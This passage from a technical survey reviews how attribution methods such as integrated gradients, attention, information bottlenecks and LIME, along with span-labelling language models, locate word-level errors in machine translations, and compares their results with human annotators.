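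Fomicheva and colleagues compared the layers on a separate development set and reported test results for layer 10. Training the model doesn't require words marked as errors, but finding which layer locates errors best does.

### Information bottlenecks

Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, measure how much of the information in a layer a network can do without. Their method was designed for image classifiers. It replaces each value r in the chosen layer with a mixture of that value and random noise:

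z = λr + (1 − λ)ε

The noise ε has the same mean and variance as the values that the network normally produces there. With λ = 1 the value passes through unchanged, and with λ = 0 only noise gets through. For each input, the method looks for the values of λ that minimise

prediction loss + β × information that z contains about r

where β sets the price of information. Noise gradually replaces whatever the network doesn't need for its answer, and the parts that keep their information get high scores.

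The method estimates the information with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the mixture and pure noise. This estimate can be too high but never too low. At λ = 1/2, a value equal to the mean counts as 0.46 bits, and a value two standard deviations from the mean counts as 1.18 bits. The score for a position is the sum of the bits in its hidden state. In one photograph, monkeys' faces had up to 3 bits per pixel, while a tree had almost none.

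A score of zero guarantees that the network doesn't need the information from that part, but as Schulz and colleagues acknowledge, the network may still use it when there is no noise. For example, in the review with both "superb" and "wonderful", where either word was enough, the method could replace one of them with noise and give it a score of zero.

*Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to BERT. On film reviews, deleting the 11% of tokens with the highest scores lowered the predicted probability by 0.229 when the scores came from the bottleneck, 0.090 when they came from integrated gradients and 0.038 when they came from LIME. On news topics, integrated gradients did slightly better than the bottleneck.

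They also found that layers 1, 8 and 9 gave the most useful scores for film reviews. Tokens are still distinct in layer 1, and the authors think the scores there mostly capture the sentiment of single words. If clues in film reviews are often separate, a layer this close to the input should work well.

### Attention weights as scores

Attention weights are available as soon as the model has run. Let A(i, j) be the weight that a head gives to token j when it updates the hidden state of token i. A common way to score token j is to average the weights it receives from all n tokens:

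score(j) = (1/n) × Σᵢ A(i, j)

Fomicheva and colleagues averaged the weights over all heads in a layer. The resulting score has no sign, and it doesn't depend on what later layers do with the information.

The attention weights may not even be unique. Suppose a head combines three tokens whose one-dimensional vectors are 0, 1 and 2. The weights (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) and (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) both produce 1, so the rest of the network receives the same input, but the second set makes the middle token look four times as important. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) proves that, except in borderline cases, different weights can give the same output whenever a text has more tokens than the head's vectors have dimensions. In BERT, that means texts of more than about 64 tokens, so short sentence pairs don't have this problem.

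Treviso and colleagues scored each head separately in a larger, 24-layer version of XLM-R. On Romanian, one head reached an AUC of 0.79, while the average of all heads in its layer reached 0.74. They improved the results further by multiplying each weight by the length of the vector it applies to, since a large weight on a short vector contributes little. *CometKiwi* (2022) multiplies the weights by the length of a gradient instead, which reflects how the prediction responds.

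### How well the scores found errors

The main results cover sentences that the raters scored below 70 because, under the rating guidelines, these contain errors. Translators had changed 35% of the words in these sentences for Romanian, 36% for Estonian and 66% for Nepali. The table shows the AUC, calculated for each sentence and then averaged.

| Method | Romanian | Estonian | Nepali |
|---|---|---|---|
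| Integrated gradients, layer 10 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Information bottleneck, layer 10 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Attention, layer 10 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| LIME, input words | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Translation system's own probabilities | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Model trained on marked words | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.82 |

For Romanian, attention ranked a changed word above an unchanged one 79% of the time, although the model was trained without word-level error labels. The supervised model did so 88% of the time. The gap was smaller when the task was to find just one error per sentence. The word ranked highest by integrated gradients was an error in 84% of the Romanian sentences, compared with 88% for the supervised model and 36% for a random ranking.

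The results for Estonian and Nepali were clearly weaker. For Estonian, the best method that didn't use marked words was to look for words the translation system had given a low probability, which requires access to that system. For Nepali, the top word from integrated gradients was an error 91% of the time, but a random word was an error 62% of the time. Fomicheva and colleagues point out that attribution came closest to the supervised model for Romanian, where the sentence scores were also the most accurate. Three languages are too few to establish that one caused the other.

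All these figures measure plausibility, so a missed error may be due to either the attribution method or the model.

*How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* tested two of the same methods on hidden states where the right attribution was known. A small network had to decide whether one digit occurred more often than another in a list. It kept only those two digits and counted them, so all their hidden states should have received equal attribution. Integrated gradients scored 0.27, the information bottleneck 0.18 and the paper's own method 0.00 on a measure of disagreement with the right attribution that runs from 0 to 0.69. Fomicheva and colleagues adapted their code from this project. Their moderate results may therefore partly reflect the attribution methods rather than the model.

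### Planted errors and the best layers

Fomicheva and colleagues also took 12,000 Spanish–English sentence pairs translated by people and planted errors in half of the translations by inserting, deleting, replacing or swapping random words. A model trained to recognise the altered sentences reached an F1 score of 0.97. The information bottleneck, applied to the model's later layers, gave the planted errors higher scores than the correct words.

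The source words received very low scores in this test. A random word in an English sentence usually looks out of place even to a reader who hasn't seen the Spanish, so the model could usually detect the error without comparing the two sentences. The test shows that hidden-state scores can locate a word that doesn't fit the words around it, but it hardly tests errors that can only be found by checking the source. On the real Estonian translations, source words also received substantial scores, as expected if the model compares the two texts.

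For all three languages, all the hidden-state methods found errors best at layers 9 to 11. These layers come just before layer 12, where the prediction depends only on the start token's hidden state. The words' hidden states no longer affect the prediction there, so integrated gradients must give them zero attribution.

The authors connect this pattern with *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (Voita, Sennrich and Titov, 2019). Voita and colleagues trained a six-layer model to guess hidden words, as BERT and XLM-R do, and measured how much each hidden state revealed about the word at its position. This amount fell at first as the state took in context, then rose again in the top two layers. Error detection might work best where a hidden state again identifies its word and also contains the relevant context. The analogy is loose, though, because the quality model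 was trained further on a task that doesn't involve guessing words.

In one Estonian example, the translation contained "You" and "Pilate" where the corrected version has the names "Evald" and "Pille". Integrated gradients gave higher scores to both wrong words and to "Evald" and "Pille" in the source. This resembles the example of *Hund* and "cat", where the error was attributed to both mismatched words. A reader can match "Pille" with "Pilate" by their spelling, but the scores don't link them.

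Names like these are also rare, and the model may have used rarity as a clue. When it predicted low quality, the words with the highest scores tended to be those that occurred least often in the translation system's training data, and when it predicted high quality, they were the most frequent ones. Rare words are harder to translate, so the model could take them as a sign of low quality without comparing the source and the translation. A word's rarity is the same in every sentence, so some of the success in finding errors may come from clues that do not depend on context, like those common in text classification.

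### Can scores for input words find errors?

The word "cat" has the same embedding in good and bad translations, but its attribution score differs, as the example with *Hund* and *Katze* showed. In tests by Poerner and colleagues, occluding input words usually identified a verb's subject, even though which word is the subject also depends on other words. Attribution to input words therefore need not fail just because translation errors depend on context.

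Fomicheva and colleagues offer LIME's low AUCs as evidence because LIME was their only method that scored input words. Their additional results complicate this argument. They repeated the evaluation on all sentences with at least one changed word, and trained a second model to predict *editing effort*, the share of words that a translator changed. The table shows the AUCs for the same sentences under both kinds of training.

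| Trained on | Method | Romanian | Estonian | Nepali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality ratings | LIME | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Quality ratings | Information bottleneck | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Quality ratings | Integrated gradients | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Quality ratings | Attention | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Editing effort | LIME | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Editing effort | Information bottleneck | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
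| Editing effort | Integrated gradients | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Editing effort | Attention | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.66 |

LIME was close to guessing with quality ratings, but with editing effort it reached 0.64 on Estonian, close to integrated gradients' 0.66, and beat the information bottleneck on both Romanian and Estonian. The errors depended on context just as much in both cases, so context cannot be the whole reason LIME failed with quality ratings.

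One possible reason for the improvement is that editing effort is by definition a sum over words. Whether a word needs changing still depends on other words, but each changed word raises the total by the same amount. LIME also fits a sum, with one weight per word, so it suits this kind of score better than it suits a rating of overall quality.

The sign of LIME's weights is another possible reason. An error should lower predicted quality and raise predicted editing effort, so its weight should be negative for the quality model and positive for the effort model. The paper uses LIME's weights as scores and does not mention reversing them for the quality model. If the authors did not reverse them, errors would tend to fall at the wrong end of the ranking. Attention and the information bottleneck never give negative scores, so this problem could not have affected them.

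The AUC also fails to reflect a partial success. In the main results for Estonian, the word that LIME ranked highest was an error in 65% of sentences, compared with 38% for a random ranking, 52% for attention and 56% for the information bottleneck.

LIME removes many words at once, which often leaves a text that no translator would write, while the other methods leave the text intact. Removing a correct word from a translation creates an omission, and removing a wrong word doesn't repair the sentence. The other methods also had the benefit of a layer chosen on the development set.

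A fairer comparison uses the same method and changes only the layer. Integrated gradients worked best at layers 9 to 11, which supports the authors' choice of hidden states. But the authors used zero vectors as the baseline, and mention that a better-informed choice could improve the results. A zero vector may represent a missing word less well in the embeddings than at layer 10, so the baseline could explain part of the difference between layers.

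Bujel, Yannakoudakis and Rei (2021), in *Zero-shot Sequence Labeling for Transformer-based Sentence Classifiers*, provide stronger evidence for the claim. They trained RoBERTa to recognise sentences that express uncertainty and, in two other data sets, sentences with grammatical errors. They used several methods to find the words responsible. A single word such as "may" often signals uncertainty, but whether a word is a grammatical error usually depends on other words. The table gives the mean average precision, which is 100 when all the right words are ranked first.

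| Method | Uncertainty | Grammar: exam essays | Grammar: mixed essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 14 | 34 | 27 |
| LIME, input words | 78 | 38 | 31 |
| Best attention head | 80 | 48 | 41 |

As the argument predicts, LIME almost equalled the best attention head on uncertainty but barely beat a random ranking on grammar. Attention also lost much of its lead over chance on grammar, so grammatical errors are harder for both methods to find. The comparison again uses LIME, and the authors picked the attention head using marked words, so the result doesn't show that every method for scoring input words would fail.

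Later work on quality models continued to consider the input. *The Inside Story* (2023) lists the length of the gradient at each translated word's embedding among the methods that earlier studies had found effective for explaining quality estimation. The evidence as a whole favors using hidden states, but it does not show that scoring input words has little chance of succeeding.

### Information mixing

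Scoring hidden states has a problem of its own, because by layer 10 the state at the position of "Pilate" also contains information from many other words. Brunner and colleagues measured this mixing in BERT. They calculated how strongly each hidden state responds to small changes in each input token, and expressed the response to token i as a share of the total:

share(i, j) = ‖∂hⱼ/∂xᵢ‖ / Σₖ ‖∂hⱼ/∂xₖ‖

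The token at the state's own position had a median share of 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, another token had the largest share in 30% of cases.

Tokens keep more of their identity than these figures suggest. The texts averaged 58 tokens, so an equal division would give each token less than 2%. Brunner and colleagues also trained a simple linear map to recover the original token from its hidden state, choosing among the tokens in the same text. Even in the last layer, it was right for 93% of tokens. A word can therefore be recovered from its hidden state even when most of the information there comes from other words.

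A hidden state can also be important when the token below it is not. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* found that the special start and separator tokens could be dropped from the input of a BERT classifier for film reviews without affecting the prediction, yet the hidden states at those two positions were the most important of all. The paper suggests that the model uses the separator position to collect information from the sentence. In a question-answering model, the states of frequent words such as "the" seemed to accumulate context in a similar way, so a high score for the hidden state at "the" doesn't necessarily mean that the word itself matters.

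Bujel and colleagues ran into this problem when they added an attention layer on top of RoBERTa and used its weights as word scores. In a sentence with the uncertainty cues "may" and "seems", every word scored 0.99 because the information had spread across all positions. Training the model with the scores squared before it combined the words led it to rely on fewer positions. "May" and "seems" still scored 0.99 afterwards, but most other words fell below 0.1.

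*Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2021) tries to reduce the effect of mixing by giving each word in the vocabulary an additional weight that is the same in every text. With one type of attention, deleting the word that scored highest on attention times its gradient changed the model's answer in 11.3% to 12.6% of cases, up from 8.2% without the additional weights. When words were scored by attention alone, the additional weights made the results worse. Fixed weights suit clues that often work separately, but not the matching of *Hund* and "cat", which depends on both words.

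A defender of hidden-state scores can reply that finding an error only requires locating the wrong word. If the state above "Pilate" contains information that the name doesn't match the source, a high score there points to the right word, even if little of the state comes from "Pilate" itself. The state even has to mix in information from other words, because it could not reveal the mismatch if it contained nothing about "Pille".

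This reply is sound if the model stores the evidence of an error at the position of the wrong word. Training on sentence scores doesn't require that, since the model could predict the score equally well with the evidence stored at a comma or at the separator. The AUC of 0.79 for Romanian suggests that the evidence is often at the wrong word, and the results for Estonian suggest that it is there less reliably. If the translation omits *nicht*, the missing word has no position in the translation, so the model can only store the evidence at the source word or at a correct word.

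## Later tests and models that mark errors directly

The 2021 experiments took their error labels from translators' corrections, which often change correct words as well as wrong ones. In *The Eval4NLP Shared Task on Explainable Quality Estimation*, Fomicheva, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues (2021) asked people to mark the words behind their ratings and invited research teams to predict the marks.

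### Human rationales for translation quality

Annotators rated machine translations from 0 to 100 in four language pairs: Estonian–English, Romanian–English, Russian–German and German–Chinese. Unless a translation was perfect, they highlighted the words that explained the rating, along with the source words that had caused the errors. If the translation left something out, they highlighted the untranslated source words. Three people annotated each Estonian and Romanian sentence, and up to four annotated the others. A word counts as an error if most of the annotators highlighted it.

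One Romanian sentence is about Serbian troops pursuing retreating Austrians. The machine translation reads "Serbian troops started pursuing Austria on 20 August in withdrawal". All three annotators highlighted "withdrawal", two highlighted "Austria" and "in", and one highlighted "20" and "August". The majority vote therefore marks three words. The labels derived from a translator's correction mark every word, because the corrected version moves the date to the front and the labelling program doesn't recognise moved words.

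"Withdrawal" is an ordinary translation of the Romanian *retragere*, and "Austria" is acceptable in most sentences about the Austrian army. They are errors here because together they describe a country in withdrawal instead of retreating soldiers.

Annotators highlighted 13% of the translated words in the Romanian data, while the correction method had marked 22% of the words in the same texts. For Estonian, the figures were 18% and 26%. The organisers measured agreement between annotators with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa ranged from 0.45 (Estonian) to 0.67 (Romanian) for translated words and from 0.42 to 0.56 for source words. For comparison, they cite values of 0.25 to 0.34 for a more detailed scheme in which experts also classify each error.

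### What the competing methods found

The table shows the AUC for translated words, using only sentences that were less than perfect.

| Method | Estonian–English | Romanian–English | Russian–German | German–Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| LIME | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| SHAP on a word-matching metric | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Several gradient methods combined, at the embeddings | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
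| Word matches read directly | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| Attention scaled by vector length | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Training on synthetic word labels | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.85 |

The organisers reversed the sign of LIME's weights so that words lowering the predicted quality would get high scores. A missing sign reversal may explain LIME's poor results in the earlier experiments, but it can't explain its poor results here. On Russian–German, LIME did worse than random scores, so correct words usually ranked above errors. The quality model had not been trained on that language pair, but its predicted ratings still correlated with the human ones at 0.50. The model could therefore distinguish good translations from bad ones to some extent, even though LIME gave high scores to the wrong words.

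The organisers suggest that the gradient methods did poorly because they scored embeddings instead of hidden states. The competition doesn't show whether this was the cause, because the team that used attention also used different quality models and chose its attention heads on data with marked errors. The order of the weaker methods also depends on the measure. By average precision, which gives more weight to the highest-ranked words, LIME slightly beat the gradient methods on both Estonian and Romanian.

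Two of the methods start from metrics that compare the source and the translation word by word, using vectors from a multilingual language model. One applied SHAP to the metric's score and reached 0.67 on Romanian. The other scored each translated word by how well it matched the source and reached 0.87, without training on marked errors. The two metrics weren't identical, so SHAP may not explain the whole gap. Still, the result fits the idea that errors are failed matches, since scoring the match itself found them better than dividing the metric's output among single words. On German–Chinese, where that metric's sentence scores did not correlate with human ratings, the matches were of little use either.

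The winning team trained its model on labelled words instead of explaining a model trained on sentence scores. To make the labels, it machine-translated texts that already had a human translation, aligned the two versions, and marked the words that didn't match. The model also learned from automatic quality scores. It marked errors almost as well on Russian–German as on Romanian, although its predicted ratings were much less accurate on Russian–German.

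The highlighted source words also allow a test on omissions, which the earlier experiments didn't include. On Romanian source words, scaled attention reached an AUC of 0.86 and LIME reached 0.48. This test mixes untranslated words with mistranslated ones, so it doesn't give a separate figure for omissions. Some omissions also have no source word to highlight. Russian has no articles, for example, so if a German translation wrongly leaves one out, no Russian word corresponds to it.

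### The 2022 competition

WMT, an annual conference on machine translation, held a similar competition in 2022. The *CometKiwi* team won with a recall of 0.486. Recall here is the share of a translation's K wrong words that are among its K highest-scoring words, so a perfect ranking would score 1.

In the team's tests with one of its models, scaling attention by gradient length instead of vector length raised the average of three accuracy measures only from 0.562 to 0.563 on one kind of data and from 0.510 to 0.524 on another. Averaging the scores of five heads raised the results more, to 0.588 and 0.563.

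The model had 384 attention heads, and the team picked the five whose scores best matched the words annotators had marked in a development set. This selection didn't test how much the predicted quality depended on those heads. The competition called for methods that don't learn from word labels, but the team used some to choose the heads.

### Metrics that compare a translation with a reference

Many automatic metrics also use a reference, a human translation of the same text. *The Inside Story* tests whether explanations of two such metrics, COMET and UniTE, highlight translation errors. Its error labels follow Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a scheme in which experts mark each error and record its type and severity.

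Both metrics use XLM-R to process text. UniTE processes the translation together with the source, the reference or both, so attention can link words across the texts. COMET turns each text into a single vector separately, then compares the three vectors. The table shows AUCs averaged over English–German, English–Russian and Chinese–English.

| Word score | UniTE, source | UniTE, reference | UniTE, both | COMET |
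|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm at the embeddings | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Attention | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Attention times gradient | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Best match in the other text | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.68 |

The last row compares the vector hᵢ of each translated token with the vectors rⱼ of the other text:

match(i) = max over j of cos(hᵢ, rⱼ)

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. If even the best match is poor, the token is probably wrong. The table's COMET result is for matches with the reference; matches with the source gave only 0.61.

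The norm of the embedding gradients did better than chance in every case, so attribution to the input contains some information about errors. The gradient norm was consistently worse on average than attention times gradient, as Fomicheva, Specia and Aletras would expect. Selection may explain part of the difference, because the attention scores combine the five best heads and the gradient norm involves no such choice. For UniTE with only the source, the gradient norm was slightly better than plain attention on English–Russian, at 0.620 against 0.612.

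All these AUCs are well below the best results in the 2021 competition. Most of the translations were good, and their errors were mainly minor.

### Wrong names, numbers and negations

The same study planted serious errors in about 2,600 correct English translations of Chinese sentences. In one, a peace initiative proposed by Vietnam became one proposed by Russia. In another, the dates of an exhibition changed from "until July 29" to "until July 2018". Other changes reversed a sentence's meaning or inserted a made-up phrase.

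Insertions were the easiest errors for both metrics to find. COMET's explanations were about as good as those of the UniTE versions that use a reference on ordinary errors, but weaker on errors in names, numbers and negations.

This pattern makes sense if errors are relations between texts. "Russia" is a normal word in a sentence about a peace initiative, and only a comparison with the source or the reference reveals the mistake. COMET computes the hidden state at "Russia" without access to either text, so that state can't contain the mismatch, while UniTE's can. COMET compares the texts only after reducing each one to a single vector, which may barely change when one country replaces another. An inserted phrase is easier to detect because it often fits badly with the words around it and has no counterpart in the reference.

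The researchers offer a similar explanation, but only as a hypothesis. They compared the metrics using the best word score for each, which was matching for COMET and attention times gradient for UniTE. "Russia" and "Vietnam" are both countries, so their vectors are probably similar, and matching could miss the swap even if COMET had lowered its score because of it. The weak explanations may therefore come from the matching method rather than from COMET. However, the researchers note that earlier studies found similar weaknesses in COMET without relying on explanations.

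### Highlights that agree with annotators

All the results so far measure agreement with annotators, so they test plausibility. One comparison in *The Inside Story* shows how little this can reveal about a metric. The researchers also computed the best matches using XLM-R before COMET's training on human ratings. The average AUC with the reference was 0.664, compared with 0.679 for COMET. XLM-R without that training doesn't predict translation quality, so there was no quality score to explain, yet its highlights agreed with the experts almost as well.

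An explanation can also miss the error and highlight correct words. One German translation had a single major error, the verb *griffen* in a sentence about getting a bite to eat. COMET gave the translation a low score, but the explanation highlighted other words, which the experts considered correct. The researchers regard the highlights as faithful because they fit the low score. They could be right, since those words may have lowered the score even though they were correct, but the fit alone doesn't prove it. A direct test would replace the highlighted words with equally good alternatives and check whether the score rises.

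*Towards Explainable Evaluation Metrics for Machine Translation* (Leiter, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with an invented case. A metric gives a score of 0.8 to "Die Dinge bekamen kompliziert" as a German translation of "Things became complicated". One explanation is that *bekamen* is the wrong word for "became" and should be *wurden*, but the meaning is still clear. Another is that "Die Dinge" has eight letters. The first is far more plausible, but nobody can tell from the text which is faithful, because the metric might depend on word length.

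Experiments on the metric could help decide between the explanations. If changing *bekamen* to *wurden* raises the score, that would support the first. The second predicts that the score will change when "Die Dinge" is replaced with "Die Sachen", which also means "the things" but has nine letters.

### Models that output error spans

Researchers can find translation errors directly, without going through a quality score, by training a model on errors marked by experts or instructing a general language model to list them. The model outputs *error spans*, stretches of the translation that it marks as wrong, usually with a severity.

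Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025), in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, describe three systems that mark translation errors directly. xCOMET learns to rate a translation and to label each of its tokens. GEMBA-MQM prompts GPT-4 to list errors in the MQM format. They built their own system, GemSpanEval, by further training Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on errors marked by experts. For each error, it writes out the wrong words, a severity and a category.

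A model that writes its answer as text needs a way to show where the error is. A program can search the translation for the words the model wrote, but this fails if those words occur more than once. In one English–German data set, 21% of the marked spans were not unique, often because they were punctuation marks or short common words. If a German sentence contains *ich* twice and only the second is wrong, the output "ich" is ambiguous. GemSpanEval therefore also writes the words before and after such a span, adding more until the whole string occurs only once.

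This raised the F1 score by just 0.08 on a scale of 0 to 100, because F1 here counts correctly marked characters and the repeated spans are so short that they contain only about 5% of all error characters. The improvement still helps an editor who needs to know which *ich* to change.

GemSpanEval averaged an F1 of 20.3 over three language pairs, and xCOMET averaged 20.5. On Japanese–Chinese, Gemma 3 without the additional training did better than both. Juraska and colleagues think this is because the task is hard and because annotators mark errors differently across years and languages.

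In *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models*, Semin, Dušek and Kasner (2026) compare the ways a model can point to part of its input. It can copy the whole text and put tags around the spans, give numerical positions, or repeat the incorrect words. Models tend to correct typing errors while copying, which is a problem when the typing error is the span they are supposed to mark. They also count characters poorly. In tests on four tasks, including translation errors, tagging was the most robust. Semin and colleagues also developed a method that prevents mismatched copies by letting the model write only words that continue a stretch of the input, though words that appear more than once in the input can still be ambiguous.

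Attribution methods don't have this difficulty, because they assign a number to every position. But they have to score the two words in "in withdrawal" separately, while a model that outputs spans can mark the phrase as one error.

### When annotators disagree

Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation*, tested how well the translation system's own uncertainty reveals errors, and how far the answer depends on who marked them. The simplest measure is surprisal:

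surprisal = −log P(word | source, preceding words)

A word has a high surprisal if the system gave it a low probability. On most of the data, the best measure was how much a word's surprisal varied when the researchers computed it ten times, each time switching off a random part of the network.

One data set had translations from English into Italian and Dutch, each corrected separately by six professional editors. The table shows F1 for finding the words that an editor had changed. For methods that give continuous scores, the F1 score is for the best possible cut-off between errors and correct words.

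| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Random | 0.27 |
| Surprisal | 0.32 |
| Variation in surprisal | 0.34 |
| xCOMET, larger version, standard output | 0.31 |
| xCOMET, larger version, error probabilities | 0.37 |
| Another editor, on average | 0.41 |

In its standard form, xCOMET was no better than simple surprisal because it marked too few words. On a separate set of English–Italian translations, its two versions found only 26% and 32% of the errors. Sarti and colleagues improved it by adding up the probabilities it gives to minor, major and critical errors at each word, so users can choose a lower cut-off. In this table, the methods have an advantage over the editors because the researchers chose the best cut-off after seeing the labels.

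With only one editor's labels, the differences between the leading methods were often too small to rank them. The researchers then counted how many editors had changed each word and correlated these counts with the methods' scores. The correlations rose as the researchers included more editors, most steeply for the variation in surprisal. That measure may therefore partly predict where people will disagree.

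Surprisal gives each word a single score, but that score reflects the relation between the texts. It doesn't show which part of the context made the word unlikely, and an unusual word can be correct.

### People and models in 2026

Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, looked for errors in machine-translated test questions for language models. In a French item about moral judgement, "Wrong" had been translated as *Faux*, which means factually false. *Faux* would be right in a quiz, so even this one-word answer has to be judged in context. Professional linguists marked errors in 225 items in nine languages. GPT-5.2's marks matched theirs best, with an F1 of 0.55 (from 0.34 to 0.78 depending on the language), compared with 0.28 for the largest version of xCOMET. Each language had only one annotator, so the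 study couldn't measure how well two people would agree.

In October 2026, Almaghout, Federmann and Gao at Apple published *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, which does compare human annotators with each other. The study used English–German and Chinese–English translations that experts had annotated in three separate rounds. The table gives F1 scores. Two spans match if they share at least one character, and in rows for a particular kind of error, both annotators must also have given the error that label.

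| Spans compared | Between people | Between models and people |
|---|---|---|
| All errors | 0.51 | 0.39–0.44 |
| Major errors | 0.45 | 0.31–0.43 |
| Minor errors | 0.33 | 0.12–0.17 |
| Mistranslations | 0.37 | 0.32–0.37 |
| Omissions | 0.36 | 0.06–0.30 |
| Awkward wording | 0.19 | 0.01–0.13 |

People agreed only moderately about where the errors were, even under this lenient rule. The models came close to the human level on mistranslations but not on minor errors. On newer data with a simpler annotation scheme, overall agreement was 0.45 between people and 0.30 to 0.31 between models and people. The Apple researchers also asked the models for the position of each error, but for every model at least 80% of the positions didn't match the words it had quoted. The researchers instead found the positions by searching for the quoted words.

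The four models were Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B. None was among the strongest available at the time. They received instructions but no examples, and three ran with little or no reasoning before answering.

Later the same month, a team mostly from Yandex reported better results with stronger models and more carefully designed prompts. In *Beyond Prompts*, Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026) collected annotations from three experts for each of 600 English–Russian translations. They developed a prompt, called ORBIT, with brief instructions and two worked examples that several experts had agreed on. One version uses GPT-5.4 alone, and the other has Claude Opus 4.6 merge the errors that it, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro found. The team also tested both versions on other languages, including samples from the translations in the Apple table.

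| F1 | Another annotator | GEMBA-MQM | ORBIT, one model | ORBIT, three models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Russian | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| English–German | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Chinese–English | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Czech–German | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| English–Italian | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| English–Chinese | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.16 |

GEMBA-MQM and the single-model version of ORBIT both used GPT-5.4 on English–Russian, so the rise from 0.31 to 0.49 comes from the prompt. In an experiment with GPT-5.2, the effect of examples depended on their quality. Two carefully chosen examples raised F1 from 0.39 to 0.45, while examples from an ordinary annotation campaign lowered it to 0.37. This may be why Almaghout and colleagues found that adding examples didn't help their models.

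Current models can therefore agree with an expert about as well as another expert does, at least for some languages. This agreement doesn't show that they find errors better than experts do. Suppose each expert marks the obvious errors plus a few debatable ones that nobody else marks. A model that marks only the obvious errors will agree with each expert more than the experts agree with each other.

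The low scores for English–Italian are also hard to interpret. The three-model version found 70% of the errors the annotator marked, but only about one in ten of its spans matched one of those errors. Many of the other spans could be false alarms or errors the annotator missed. Missed errors are plausible because, in the English–Russian data, annotators from the regular WMT campaign found only 12% of the errors marked by the experts.

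### Marking an error and explaining a score

Leiter and colleagues say an explanation of a translation metric can be either an account of how the metric reached its score or information that makes the score easier to understand. A list of errors can provide the second without the first. For example, Google's MetricX-25 predicts a quality score, and GemSpanEval, a separate Google model also from 2025, marks errors. Even if GemSpanEval marked every error correctly, its output would not show why MetricX-25 gave a translation a low score.

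A single model that produces both a score and a list of errors may also base the score on something else. The link is certain only if a formula calculates the score from the errors, as in the standard MQM scheme:

penalty = 5 × major errors + 1 × minor errors + 0.1 × punctuation errors

A translation with one major and two minor errors gets a penalty of 7. Correcting the major error removes 5 points, whatever the other errors are, and leaves 2. As with editing effort, each error adds to the total independently once someone has marked it, but the formula doesn't explain why they marked it. If a model marks "withdrawal", the penalty shows how much the word added to the total, but not which Romanian word it fails to convey or why the model marked it.

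Some serious faults don't belong to particular words. In the Apple study, about 60% of the translations that should have been in Egyptian Arabic were in Modern Standard Arabic. Human annotators consistently gave these translations zero, but the models gave them high scores despite being instructed to give zero to a translation in the wrong language or variety. The translations were accurate, so comparing them with the source word by word would not have revealed the problem.
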